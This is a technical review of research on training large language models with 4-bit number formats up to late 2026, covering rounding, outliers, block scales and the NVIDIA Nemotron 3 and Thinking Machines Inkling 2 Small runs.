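Moving the core of attention from 16 to 8 bits speeds up training a little. In NVIDIA's MLPerf runs, it made the attention kernels up to 1.3 times as fast, which sped up the training of Llama 3.1 8B by 5% overall. PyTorch's *Low Precision Flash Attention 4* reports that Meta engineers got larger attention speedups with MXFP8, up to 1.6 times over BF16 in the forward pass and 1.52 times in the backward pass. Meta already uses the software in production, though to train its advertising model rather than a language model.

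Attention is much harder to do in 4 bits. It consists of two matrix multiplications with softmax between them, and 4-bit hardware doesn't speed up softmax. The GPU must also convert the resulting probabilities to 4 bits before the second multiplication. In *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, Hu (2026) made the forward pass up to 2.13 times as fast as in BF16 for running finished models. But every training run that stored the probabilities and the values they multiply in MXFP4 diverged, so Hu kept both in FP8 for training.

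Much of the remaining gain disappeared in the full training process. The core of the backward pass became 1.41 times as fast, but preparing its 8-bit inputs took as much time as this saved. A complete training step was at most 1.14 times as fast, and a run on 64 GPUs was 1.11 times as fast, even with the linear layers around attention running in NVFP4. After 100 billion tokens, the validation loss was 3.9% higher than in BF16. Closing that gap would probably take far more than 11% extra training, which would outweigh the speedup.

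### Faster software for everything else

Ordinary software work can speed up training as much as a change of number format. On DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA raised the GB300's speed from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU in three months, a 27% gain on the same chips. In its MLPerf entry for that model, overlapping communication with computation gave 8%, fused kernels and less waiting for the CPU gave another 8% or more, and balancing the work between groups of GPUs gave 4%. NVIDIA notes that uneven work between groups matters more as kernels get faster.

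These improvements help 8-bit training too, but they increase the gain from 4-bit arithmetic because multiplication then takes up a larger share of the time. In NVIDIA's B200 test, moving to NVFP4 sped up work that took only about a third of the FP8 run's time. If better software cut the time for the rest by a third, NVFP4's speedup over FP8 would rise from 1.20 to 1.27 times on a B200, and from 1.28 to 1.39 times on a B300.

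## What still goes wrong in 4-bit training: research to late 2026

Since September 2025, researchers have reduced the loss gap between 4-bit and 16-bit training to about 1% for models of 8 to 30 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens. The remaining gap has several causes, and some fixes that worked in one experiment failed in another.

### Weight gradients and random rounding

In *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, researchers at Penn State and AMD trained Llama 3.1 8B on AMD's MI355X chips and moved the three multiplications from FP8 to MXFP4 one at a time. They counted how many more tokens each version needed than FP8 to reach a fixed quality target.

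| Multiplications in MXFP4 | No remedy | Stochastic rounding | Random Hadamard transform | Fixed Hadamard transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 8–9% | 8–9% | 8–9% | 8–9% |
| Forward and activation gradient | 10–11% | 10–11% | 10–11% | 10–11% |
| All three | 26–27% | Did not converge | Did not converge | 8–9% |

Computing the weight gradient in 4 bits caused most of the damage, and a Hadamard transform without random signs removed that damage. With the transform, the run needed slightly fewer tokens with all three multiplications in 4 bits than with only two, so differences of about two points are probably noise. The full 4-bit version processed tokens 20% faster than FP8 and reached the target 9–10% sooner.

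The two failures are surprising, because NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight model needed stochastic rounding and did better with random signs. The number format can't be the whole explanation, since Tseng and colleagues had used both techniques successfully with MXFP4. A second AMD team, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), also did so in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, where adding both techniques lowered the model's loss from 3.438 to 3.390.

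One difference is that the Llama study tested the techniques separately. Without a Hadamard transform to spread outliers, stochastic rounding adds much more noise. The study also doesn't specify which numbers it rounded stochastically, and that choice matters. NVIDIA's small model diverged when the researchers applied stochastic rounding to weights or activations. Hu used it only for the activation gradient, with a fixed-sign Hadamard transform for the weight gradient. With this setup, an 8-billion-weight MXFP4 model trained stably for 160 billion tokens.

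The length of the test may matter too. Noise slows training immediately, while a small bias takes time to build up, so a short run can miss the benefit of unbiased rounding. None of this explains why the random Hadamard transform failed. Random signs cancel out in the product, as the transform does, and on average they should spread outliers as well as the transform does without them. A software fault is one possible cause. The researchers warn that their recipe may not carry over to other models.

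Random signs caused no such trouble in much longer NVFP4 runs. Agrusa and colleagues started from NVIDIA's recipe and added newer techniques step by step, training a model with 30 billion weights on 400 billion tokens each time. The step with the largest gain replaced stochastic rounding with a method from *Quartet II* and improved the block scales in the backward pass. The method applies a Hadamard transform with newly drawn signs, then corrects each block's scale so that the errors average to zero.

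In a separate comparison, the researchers kept the last 15% of layers in BF16 and varied the rounding method in the backward pass. A version without the *Quartet II* correction did about as well as the versions with it. The rounding method may therefore matter less once the most sensitive layers are in 16 bits.

### Where outliers come from

Outliers also cause problems in the forward pass, and their location changes during training. Dong, Fan and colleagues (*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, 2026) tracked them in models with 1.3 and 1.7 billion weights. Early in training, the largest activations moved between channels (fixed positions in the activation vector). By step 15,000 they had settled in a small set of "hot" channels.

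The researchers traced the outliers to three common components:

- **Softmax** can give irrelevant tokens almost no weight only if the model learns large differences between attention scores. The largest score grew from 4 to 10 during training.
- **SwiGLU**, the usual activation function in feed-forward layers, multiplies two projections of the same input. As training makes the two sets of weights more alike, the output grows roughly with the square of the input.
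- **Gates in linear attention**, a cheaper alternative to softmax attention, decide how much of the earlier text to forget. They need inputs from about −120 to 80 to switch fully between forgetting and remembering.

Because the hot channels stay in place, Dong and colleagues could identify them periodically instead of at every step. They calculated the rounding error in those channels and added it back to the result. They also kept the layers just after the attention comparison in higher precision. These changes reduced the loss gap from 0.94% to 0.58% in a 1.3-billion-weight model trained on 60 billion tokens.

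Outliers tended to collect in the last four layers, which fits NVIDIA's finding that the end of the network is the most sensitive part. In Hu's tests with NVIDIA's software, protecting the last four blocks of an 8-billion-weight model by keeping them in BF16 reduced the loss gap from 1.34% to 0.87% and slowed training by only about 2%.

Which other layers are sensitive depends on the architecture. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* reports that NVFP4 turned as many as 40% of the values in some Mamba output layers to zero, so NVIDIA kept those layers in higher precision, along with the linear layers around attention.

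### Better block scales

In *Four Over Six*, Cook, Guo and colleagues (2025) rounded a trained Llama 3.1 8B model to NVFP4. They found that most of the loss in quality came from numbers that land near 5 after scaling, between FP4's two largest values, 4 and 6. Storing the block scales more precisely hardly helped.

One remedy is to map a block's largest value to either 6 or 4. Suppose a block contains 10, 20, 30 and 40. NVFP4 normally maps the 40 to 6, which requires a scale of 40/6, or 6.67, stored as 6.5. The 30 then becomes 4.6, rounds to 4, the nearest 4-bit value, and comes back as 26. If 40 maps to 4 instead, the scale is 10 and all four numbers are exact. But for a block with 15, 30, 120 and 180, mapping the maximum to 6 is exact and mapping it to 4 is not. The software rounds each block both ways and keeps the version with the smaller squared error. This slows the conversion to 4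 bits by less than 15%, and it brought the training loss of a 30-billion-weight model closer to the loss with BF16.

The UE5M3 format addresses the limited range of NVFP4's scales. NVFP4 stores its scales in E4M3, whose sign bit is unused because scales are never negative. UE5M3 uses that bit as a fifth exponent bit, which raises the largest scale from 448 to 61,440 and lowers the smallest from 2^−9 to 2^−17.

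With this much range, the software doesn't need to find a tensor's maximum before every conversion. In *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*, it updated the maximum only every 50 steps, and values could grow 137-fold in between before a scale overflowed. The researchers tested the format on an 8-billion-weight model with 189 billion tokens:

| Recipe | Final training loss | Compared with BF16 |
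|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.265 | – |
| NVIDIA's recipe with UE5M3 scales | 2.290 | +1.1% |
| UE5M3, no Hadamard transform or BF16 layers | 2.309 | +1.9% |
| NVIDIA's recipe | 2.347 | +3.6% |
| NVFP4, no Hadamard transform or BF16 layers | 2.442 | +7.8% |

The last run had repeated loss spikes, while the UE5M3 run without these protections was stable. But the result for NVIDIA's standard recipe looks unusually poor. When Agrusa and colleagues used that recipe to train the same architecture on a trillion tokens, the gap was only about 1.4%. The UE5M3 researchers trained each version once, and they had to resume the NVIDIA run halfway through with its data order reset. The new format's real advantage is therefore probably smaller than in the table. Blackwell chips don't support UE5M3 scales, so the researchers emulated them in software.

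A third line of work builds on the square blocks that NVIDIA uses to keep the rounded weights consistent between the forward and backward passes. In *Stable FP4 Training via Transposition-Invariant Block Quantization*, Rahimifar, Darabi and colleagues (2026) used square blocks for gradients as well as weights. After 100 billion tokens, a model with 1 billion weights had a loss gap of 1.1%, compared with about 2% for other 4-bit methods. When they switched attention's queries and keys to an 8-bit format to make training more stable, the gap increased to 1.6%.

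They consider this consistency between the forward and backward passes sufficient for practical 4-bit training, but other results suggest there is a trade-off with accuracy. Agrusa and colleagues got a lower loss when they replaced NVIDIA's square weight blocks with ordinary blocks of 16 values.

### Weights that keep flipping

Some of the damage comes from how rounding interacts with small weight updates. FP4's two smallest magnitudes are 0 and 0.5, so the rounding boundary between them is 0.25. A master weight that is 0.251 after scaling rounds to 0.5. An update of −0.002 makes it round to 0 instead, and the next update may reverse the change.

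*TetraJet-v2* shows that more and more weights end up close to the boundary between two 4-bit values late in training. The master weights barely move as the learning rate approaches zero, but their 4-bit copies keep jumping from one value to the other. This may be one reason the loss gap in NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight run widened when the learning rate fell.

To find these weights, the software adds up how far each master weight and its 4-bit copy have moved over a number of steps. If the copy has moved much further, the software sets the master weight equal to the copy, which puts it well away from the boundary. This doesn't immediately change the model's output, because the chip was already using the rounded value. Together with better rounding and outlier control, these resets halved the loss gap on average in models with up to 370 million weights.

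### Mixture-of-experts models

NVIDIA's first long 4-bit run left out expert layers. Wang and colleagues at AMD tested them by training GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI architecture with 20 billion weights, from scratch in simulated MXFP4. They used 4 bits for all linear and expert layers except the output layer and the small networks that choose the experts.

| Version | Final validation loss | Steps to the target loss |
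|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 3.3283 | 15,360 |
| MXFP4 with NVIDIA's techniques | 3.3418 | 18,432 (+20%) |
| The same, with resets for flipping weights | 3.3350 | 16,128 (+5%) |

The resets halved the gap in final loss, from 0.4% to 0.2%. The measured share of extra steps fell further, from 20% to 5%, but 5% is the smallest delay the team could have detected because it measured validation loss only every 768 steps.

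The training run also covered only about 2 billion tokens in 16,128 steps, and the learning rate was still close to its peak. The run ended before the phase in which flipping weights should do the most harm, so the resets might help more in a full run. But the small gap is weak evidence of how MXFP4 would perform over trillions of tokens.

Several other techniques failed, even though some of them reduced the error in individual multiplications, so more accurate multiplication does not guarantee a better model. A smoother substitute for the gradient of the rounding function, based on an idea from the first FP4 experiments, raised the loss by 0.201. Using *QuEST*'s method of clipping outliers raised it by 0.181. Adding an extra scale for larger blocks improved the accuracy of individual multiplications the most but lowered the loss by only 0.004.

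Longer NVFP4 tests suggest that expert layers don't make 4-bit training especially difficult. Agrusa and colleagues' 30-billion-weight model with expert layers, which uses about 3 billion weights per token, had a loss gap of about 0.8% after a trillion tokens. The gap was about 1.2% for their 8-billion-weight dense model, which has no expert layers.

### Attention, optimizer state and embeddings

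Most 4-bit recipes cover only the linear layers. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) also moved parts of attention and the optimizer to NVFP4 in *Full-Stack FP4*. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on 64 billion tokens, without keeping any blocks entirely in BF16. Its loss was 2.286, compared with 2.267 in BF16, a difference of 0.8%. They estimate that closing the gap would take about 8% more tokens.

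Attention needs seven matrix multiplications, two in the forward pass and five in the backward pass. Ding and colleagues ran four of them in 4 bits and kept three in BF16, including the one that multiplies the attention probabilities by the values. Small probabilities can be lost in 4 bits. If a block contains one probability of 0.6 and fifteen of 0.02, totaling 0.9, mapping the largest to 6 gives a scale of 0.1. Each 0.02 then becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero, which removes a third of the block's attention. Hu's earlier attempts to store the probabilities in MXFP4 during training failed.

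The optimizer state is also difficult to store in 4 bits, because Adam divides each weight's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. If a small average rounds to zero, the update can become enormous. These averages are also never negative and vary widely in size. Ding and colleagues therefore took the square root of the averages, subtracted the local mean and applied a Hadamard transform before rounding to 4 bits. This halved the rounding error, and leaving out any of the three steps soon made a 1-billion-weight model unstable. Including scales and means, the stored average takes about 5 bits per weight instead of the usual 32.

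One method for the linear layers splits each weight matrix in two. A small BF16 part holds the matrix's strongest directions, and an NVFP4 part holds the rest. In a 1-billion-weight model trained on 20 billion tokens, this reduced the loss gap from 1.40% to 0.61%. The BF16 part adds 4% more weights, which accounts for some of the improvement.

Some of these comparisons are hard to interpret. Moving attention alone to 4 bits seemed to reduce the gap from 1.40% to 0.47%. More rounding shouldn't improve a model that much, so the runs probably varied a lot or differed in some other way. The combined recipe is promising, but the study doesn't reliably show how much each part worsens the model.

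Even this recipe leaves the embeddings and the output layer out of its 4-bit multiplications, though it compresses their optimizer state. Converting the embeddings would gain little, because looking up a token's vector involves no matrix multiplication. Converting the output layer would help more in small models, where that layer can take a noticeable share of the time.

### Larger models and longer runs

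The loss gap seems to shrink as models get larger, but the evidence is indirect. Rahimifar and colleagues measured gaps of 1.1%, 0.9% and 0.8% for models with 1, 7 and 30 billion weights. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* reports a gap of just under 1% for the 30-billion-weight Nemotron 3 Nano and under 0.6% for a larger model that uses 8 billion weights per token. In both cases, other things changed along with size. Only the largest model in the first series had expert layers, and NVIDIA's larger model also used more weights per token.

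Agrusa and colleagues provide the most careful long comparison, but it doesn't isolate size either, because their two models also differed in architecture, data and learning rate. Their combined recipe beat NVIDIA's original by 0.24 percentage points on the 8-billion-weight model and 0.36 on the 30-billion-weight one. Both differences are several times the variation between identical runs. Closing the remaining 1.2% gap on the smaller model would take roughly 45% more training, based on the rate in NVIDIA's comparison of 4-bit formats of 36% more tokens per percentage point.

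The effect of longer training depends on the recipe. When Agrusa and colleagues put all linear layers in 4 bits, the gap grew throughout training, and the 8-billion-weight model eventually diverged. When they kept the last 15% of layers in BF16, both models stayed stable, but the gap widened as the learning rate fell.

The loss gap between 4-bit and BF16 training does not necessarily widen in much longer runs. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-weight model that NVIDIA trained in NVFP4. At 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, the company copied the model, switched the copy to BF16 and trained it briefly. Over the first 5 billion tokens after each switch, the copy's loss was 0.27%, 0.28% and 0.25% lower than the 4-bit run's. This test measures how much loss a short period of BF16 training recovers. A model trained in BF16 from the start might have done better still, so the true gap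 could be larger.

It is also unclear whether every model needs some layers in higher precision. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports a 4-billion-weight model trained on 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without exempting its first or last layers. That is 15 times as many tokens as Agrusa and colleagues' model had been trained on when it began to diverge. Dory is a normalized transformer, an unusual design that keeps the model's internal vectors at a fixed length and may therefore produce fewer extreme values. Its developers switched to BF16 shortly after the learning rate began to fall, so the run doesn't show whether 4 bits would have worked in that phase.

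Switching to higher precision may not save a training run that is already failing. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* describes a small test network that always failed around step 5,100 in MXFP8. Switching to 32 bits at step 4,500 prevented the failure, but switching at step 5,080 only delayed it. Nemotron 3 Ultra's training also diverged at one point, and switching everything to BF16 did not help. Either 4-bit arithmetic was not the cause, or the switch came too late.

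Developers therefore need to detect problems early, but short tests are unreliable. In Agrusa and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of recipes did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. Most of the studies above stopped before that point or not long after it.

### Which problems remain

The table sorts the main obstacles by how well the available fixes have worked. "Solved" means training was stable with a small loss gap at the scale tested.

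| Status | Obstacle | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at tested scale | Stable training with some layers in higher precision | NVFP4 runs of a trillion tokens or more |
| Solved at tested scale | Expert layers | Gaps below 1% after a trillion tokens in NVFP4 |
| Solved only for some settings | All linear layers in 4 bits | Dory was stable for 4.5 trillion tokens, but an 8-billion-weight hybrid model diverged after 300 billion |
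| Solved only for some settings | Weight gradients in MXFP4 | Random rounding and random signs worked in some experiments and failed in another |
| Solved only for some settings | Flipping weights | Resets helped, but only in small models or very short runs |
| Solved only for some settings | Optimizer state in 4 bits | Stable for 64 billion tokens at 3 billion weights |
| Open | Matching BF16 while the learning rate falls | The gap still widens in this phase, so developers may have to finish in higher precision |
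| Open | Attention probabilities in 4 bits | Training diverged, or researchers kept this step in 8 or 16 bits |
| Open | Predicting long runs from short ones | Rankings of recipes can change after 150 billion tokens |

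## The first large models trained in 4 bits, 2026

In 2026 two developers published models with more than 100 billion weights, pretrained with 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA ran all three matrix multiplications in NVFP4 for most linear layers of Nemotron 3 Super and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Thinking Machines Lab used NVFP4 only in the forward pass of Inkling 2 Small's expert layers, but kept the same arithmetic from the start of pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning.

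| | Nemotron 3 Super | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 120 billion | 550 billion | 594 billion |
| Active weights (used for each token) | 12 billion | 55 billion | 17 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 25 trillion | 20 trillion | – |
| Estimated pretraining operations | 1.8 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^24 | – |
| Forward pass | NVFP4 in most linear layers | NVFP4 in most linear layers | NVFP4 in expert layers |
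| Gradients | NVFP4 in most linear layers | NVFP4 in most linear layers | MXFP8 |

### Nemotron 3 Super

NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight run had only imitated 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a run that used the chips' actual 4-bit multipliers and lasted two and a half times as many tokens. The company kept the main parts of its earlier recipe but chose the exceptions more carefully:

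- The last 15% of the network stayed in BF16 for stability.
- The linear layers around attention stayed in BF16 because the model has few attention layers and NVIDIA wanted to keep them accurate.
- The layers that predict tokens beyond the next one stayed in BF16, as did the embeddings.
- So did the latent projections, which shrink each token's vector from 4,096 to 1,024 numbers before it enters the experts and expand it again afterwards. They are too small to affect the speed much.
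- The Mamba output layers ran in MXFP8, because NVFP4 had turned many of their values into zeros in smaller models.

Training was stable for all 25 trillion tokens, but the 4-bit arithmetic caused more and more weight gradients to become exactly zero. By the end, this affected 7% of the model's parameters. When a weight's gradient is zero, that training step provides no signal for adjusting it.

The zeros came mainly from the expert layers. Each expert has two weight matrices, and the weights along some of the channels between them shrank towards zero during training. NVIDIA's recipe gives each square block of 256 weights a single scale to keep the forward and backward passes consistent, so channels with small weights often share a scale with channels with large ones. Any weight smaller than about 1/24 of the largest in its block rounds to zero. When a channel's weights in the second matrix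 round to zero, its activation gradients become zero, and so do the gradients for its weights in the first matrix.

To find out how much of this was due to the format, NVIDIA trained the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano on a trillion tokens in both BF16 and NVFP4. The NVFP4 version had about three times as many zero gradients, but the number fell back to normal when the researchers switched a partly trained copy to BF16. The BF16 version eventually developed the same weak channels, but took at least 10 trillion tokens to accumulate as many zeros. Four-bit arithmetic therefore seems to speed up a process that happens anyway. It isn't clear how much harm this does, since many of the gradients that became zero were already tiny.

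NVIDIA also tested its earlier advice to finish a run at higher precision. At 19 trillion tokens, a trillion before the learning rate was due to fall, it switched a copy of Super to MXFP8 and trained it for another 1.6 trillion tokens. The loss improved, but no benchmark score showed a lasting gain, so the company stayed in NVFP4 to the end. This is evidence that a small loss gap may not matter much in practice. But the test covered only the first 0.6 trillion of the 5 trillion tokens over which the learning rate fell, and the loss gap in the 12-billion-weight run had widened as its learning rate fell.

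### Nemotron 3 Ultra's size and mix of formats

Ultra's pretraining took roughly 6.6 × 10^24 operations (6 per active weight per token × 55 billion active weights × 20 trillion tokens), about nine times as many as the 12-billion-weight run.

Ultra's total is still well short of the largest runs. Inflection AI reported about 10^25 operations for Inflection-2 in 2023. Thinking Machines Lab trained the first Inkling model, which has 41 billion active weights, on 45 trillion tokens, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations by the same formula. NVIDIA itself estimates that training frontier models takes tens to hundreds of yottaflops, a range that starts above Ultra's total. A run of 3 × 10^26 operations, within that range, would be 45 times as large as Ultra's.

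Ultra used Super's recipe, with the last 16 of its 108 layers at higher precision. The layer sizes in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* imply that roughly two thirds of the linear-layer arithmetic ran in NVFP4, about a tenth (the Mamba output layers) in MXFP8, and the remaining quarter in BF16.

At a GB200's peak rates, that last quarter would take up about half of the time spent on linear layers. The whole mix would be about 1.4 times as fast as an 8-bit recipe that kept the same layers in BF16, but only about 1.1 times as fast as one that ran every linear layer in 8 bits. NVIDIA's accounts of the two pretraining runs don't include a measured speedup, so these limits are the best available guide.

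### What the BF16 branches showed

NVIDIA had no full BF16 run of Ultra to compare with, since that would have meant paying for a second training run. Instead, it copied the model at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each copy in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens. On average, the 4-bit run's training loss was less than 0.4% above that of the copies.

The gap was still growing in the first two tests. It rose from just under 0.3% right after the switch to 0.33% and 0.34% over the last 5 billion tokens. In the third test it fell to 0.03%, but this was not an improvement, because training was starting to diverge in both versions by then and their losses moved closer together as they got worse.

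The true gap could be somewhat larger than 0.34%, since 74 billion tokens is less than 0.4% of the run. But it is probably smaller than the gaps of around 1% measured in models with 8 to 30 billion weights.

Closing a 0.34% gap in loss would take about 11% more tokens at the rate NVIDIA found in its trillion-token comparison of 4-bit formats (1.36^0.34 = 1.11). The real figure is probably higher, because loss falls more slowly after 20 trillion tokens than after one. The scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues predicts that about twice as many tokens would be needed, though it overestimated the extra tokens needed in the trillion-token comparison. Whether Ultra's 4-bit arithmetic saved any compute depends on where in this range the true figure lies. Super's test suggests that closing the gap may do little for benchmark scores.

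### Two divergences

Ultra's training went wrong twice. The first failure, at about 8 trillion tokens, involved low precision outside the 4-bit multiplications. To speed up the exchange of gradients between GPUs, NVIDIA had started adding up the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of 32 bits. Ultra has two extra blocks that predict tokens further ahead, and each contributes to these gradients with a weight of only 0.05. BF16 values just above 1 are 1/128 apart, so adding anything smaller than about 0.004 to 1 changes nothing. The extra blocks' contributions mostly disappeared, and the second extra block's loss began to spike before the main loss did. NVIDIA went back to an earlier checkpoint and restored the 32-bit sums, and training recovered.

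The second failure came at around 16 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA never found the cause. Warning signs had appeared from about 7.5 trillion tokens, when activations in the early layers started growing. Those activations spiked at about 11 trillion, and by 12 trillion the busiest expert in the first expert layer received about 12 times its fair share of tokens. NVIDIA avoided the divergence by going back to 15 trillion tokens and lowering the learning rate straight away, and it cut the run to 20 trillion tokens.

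Switching to BF16 did not prevent the divergence, and Super trained stably on 25 trillion tokens, which is further evidence that 4-bit arithmetic was not the cause. But without a full BF16 run of the same model, a developer planning a much larger run can't rule out that 4-bit rounding contributed.

The finished base model scored 79.1 on MMLU-Pro, while four other large open base models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, scored between 63 and 69. NVIDIA used different training data, including synthetic questions modelled on the training sets of benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number format. But it does show that a model pretrained in 4 bits can compete with the best open models of its size.

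### Inkling 2 Small and the case for precise gradients

Thinking Machines Lab made almost the opposite choice about where to save bits. Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion weights, of which 17 billion are active, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. It is slightly larger than Ultra in total but does less than a third of the arithmetic per token, so it would have needed about 65 trillion training tokens to match Ultra's compute.

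Thinking Machines Lab trained it on GB300s. In the forward pass, the lab prioritized keeping rounding errors small. In the backward pass, it tolerated larger errors as long as they weren't consistently too high or too low, because random errors average out over many tokens.

Suppose the true gradient for a weight is 1, and rounding changes each token's contribution by about 10%, up or down at random. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of values, so an average over 10,000 tokens is off by about 0.1%. If rounding also makes every contribution 1% too small, the average stays 1% too low no matter how many tokens it includes. Similarly, over 10,000 training steps, random errors of equal size add up to about 100 times a single error, while a constant bias adds up to 10,000 times its size in one step.

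The forward pass has no such protection, because each prediction comes from a single pass through the network and the same rounding errors in the weights affect every token.

Re-quantization with stochastic rounding keeps bias out of the gradients. Re-quantization means rounding numbers again for the backward pass, where the blocks have to run in a different direction. Rounding already rounded values to the nearest number can skew the errors one way, and stochastic rounding prevents this.

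NVIDIA's two models show that 4-bit gradients can also work in long runs, and by Castro and colleagues' figures, they are the better choice if only training cost matters. Thinking Machines Lab gave higher priority to having the model run in 4 bits during training exactly as it does in use.

Once arithmetic was faster, communication between GPUs became a bottleneck. In a large mixture-of-experts model, the experts are spread over many GPUs, which constantly exchange data about tokens. The company reduced the delay by rounding this data to fewer bits before sending it. NVIDIA's first divergence shows that using fewer bits outside the multiplications can also be risky, although that case involved summing gradients, not just sending them.

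### Why pretraining gained 8% and reinforcement learning 20%

Compared with training entirely in MXFP8, the recipe sped up the company's largest pretraining jobs by 8% and its largest reinforcement-learning jobs by 20%. Both gains look small for a chip that multiplies three times as fast in NVFP4 as in MXFP8.

By Amdahl's law, the 8% gain in pretraining is what you would get from tripling the speed of about 11% of the run.

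This is plausible for a recipe that changes only the forward pass of the expert layers. The forward pass is a third of a layer's multiplications, so if it took 11% of the time, all of the expert layers' multiplications took about 33%. Also running their backward pass in NVFP4 would have raised the speedup to about 1.29, so the company gave up roughly that extra speed for more precise gradients. The estimate is crude because the 8% also includes the time saved by compressing communication and the time spent converting numbers to 4 bits, and because real multiplications rarely become fully three times as fast.

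Reinforcement learning gains more because the model spends much of its time generating answers, which can each run to tens of thousands of tokens. Generation uses only the forward pass and produces one token at a time, so the chips have to read the weights from memory again for each token. NVFP4 weights take up less space than MXFP8 weights, so the chips can read them up to 1.83 times as fast. If work that took about 37% of the time sped up by this factor, the overall speedup would be 20%.

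Moving only the expert layers to 4 bits gives most of this benefit, because they contain nearly all of the weights. LMSYS, a group that develops open software for running language models, calculates that experts hold 97.8% of DeepSeek-V3's weights.

Generation was also usually the slowest part of Ultra's reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that NVIDIA made generation 1.46 times as fast by having the model draft five tokens ahead and check them in one pass. Four-bit arithmetic is therefore only one of several ways to speed up generation.

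### When the sampler and the trainer round differently

Developers usually run two copies of the model during reinforcement learning, which can create a rounding problem that pretraining doesn't have. The sampler generates answers with software built for serving users. The trainer computes the gradients and updates the weights, which the developer then copies back to the sampler. The basic method assumes that both copies assign the same probabilities to the same text. If they round numbers differently, their probabilities differ, as if they were two different models.

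Suppose the sampler chose a token to which it gave a probability of 0.30, while the trainer gives the same token 0.27. The trainer is then learning from an answer it would have been less likely than the sampler to produce. Software can correct for this by multiplying the token's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities, here 0.9, but the correction gets noisier as the copies' probabilities diverge.

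The mismatch grows with the length of the answer. If the two probabilities differ by a random 1% at each token, the probabilities of a whole 10,000-token answer typically differ by a factor of about 2.7 (e^(0.01 × √10,000)). Expert layers can also make the mismatch jump, because a small rounding difference may send a token to a different expert.

In its NVFP4 software, LMSYS dealt with the problem in several places:

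- **Rounding rules.** The sampler and the trainer produce identical results down to the last bit. To achieve this, the group had to switch off a faster but less exact method that is normal in serving software.
- **Scales.** Standard NVFP4 uses one scale for a whole tensor, so the rounding of a token depends on which other tokens happen to be in the batch. A later token can even affect the rounding of earlier ones, which leaks information about the text the model is supposed to predict. LMSYS gives each token its own scale instead.
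- **Expert choices.** The trainer reuses the sampler's choice of experts for each token.
- **Sensitive layers.** Keeping the last 15% of layers in BF16 reduced the mismatch noticeably, but keeping the first layers in BF16 did not. NVIDIA had found the same pattern in pretraining.

The group also computes the gradients in BF16. It argues that the useful updates in reinforcement learning are small and the gradients are noisy, so extra rounding noise could easily overwrite abilities the model already has.

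LMSYS tested the software by training a 30-billion-weight model on mathematics problems with eight B200s, four generating answers and four training the model. It compared BF16 with three MXFP8 versions and two NVFP4 versions. Scores rose at nearly the same rate in all six, even though the low-precision versions had a larger mismatch. Both NVFP4 versions generated answers faster than BF16.

The training phase of the NVFP4 runs was slower than in BF16 because the software computed the tokens' scales in a separate step. This fits Thinking Machines Lab's experience that the benefit in reinforcement learning comes mostly from generation. The results are encouraging, but the test was limited to answers of at most 8,192 tokens, and the version with ordinary BF16 gradients still had occasional gradient spikes. According to LMSYS, the start-up humans& already uses related recipes in production for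 much longer tasks.

Thinking Machines Lab avoids much of this mismatch by using one set of number formats throughout. Both copies of the model run their forward pass in the same formats, and the model has trained with that rounding since the start of pretraining.

### Which model is the largest

In June 2026 NVIDIA described Ultra as the largest demonstration of stable and accurate NVFP4 training that it knew of. In November Thinking Machines Lab described Inkling 2 Small as the largest model it knew of that a developer had trained end to end with a native 4-bit forward pass. The two descriptions use different criteria, so both can be right.

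Inkling 2 Small has more total weights than Ultra, 594 billion against 550 billion, but Ultra has more than three times as many active weights, and more of its training arithmetic was in 4 bits. The more important difference is that Thinking Machines Lab kept the same number formats for Inkling 2 Small from the first pretraining step to the last answer generated in reinforcement learning, so the finished model was already a 4-bit model.

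NVIDIA pretrained Ultra in NVFP4 but made the 4-bit version for users by converting the finished BF16 model. In that version, only the experts selected for each token are in NVFP4. The experts that process every token and the Mamba layers are in FP8, and the linear layers around attention are in BF16. The average is 5.03 bits per weight. In tests on an unfinished version of the model, converting to an average of 4.85 bits lowered the score on a long-document benchmark by 2.4 points. Pretraining a layer in NVFP4 evidently doesn't guarantee that it can later run in NVFP4 without losing accuracy, at least if the developer changes the arithmetic in between.

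The only other long 4-bit pretraining run with published details appears to be *Dory1.0-4B*, a far smaller model. Its developers trained on the same data as Ultra and ran about 4.5 trillion of the planned 6 trillion tokens in NVFP4. This made training about 20% faster than in BF16, whereas NVIDIA measured gains of 50% or more on models with 8 billion weights. Dory's smaller size probably explains part of the difference.

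## What the leading labs are known to do, as of December 2026

It is still unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta has pretrained a flagship model in 4 bits. Much more is known about their chips, which have changed considerably since late 2025. Google now has a training chip that is twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, while Anthropic still does much of its work on Amazon chips that gain no speed from 4-bit numbers. The large Chinese developers publish more about their methods, and their publications so far suggest that they pretrain in 8 or 16 bits.

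### The position in December 2025

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, looked into 4-bit training to compare NVIDIA's Blackwell chips with the older Hopper chips, which have no 4-bit multipliers. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published on 7 December, IFP said it knew of no flagship model trained in FP4. Industry experts told IFP that AI companies were not yet using Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed for training, and that it was an open question whether they would learn to. IFP thought some might start in 2026.

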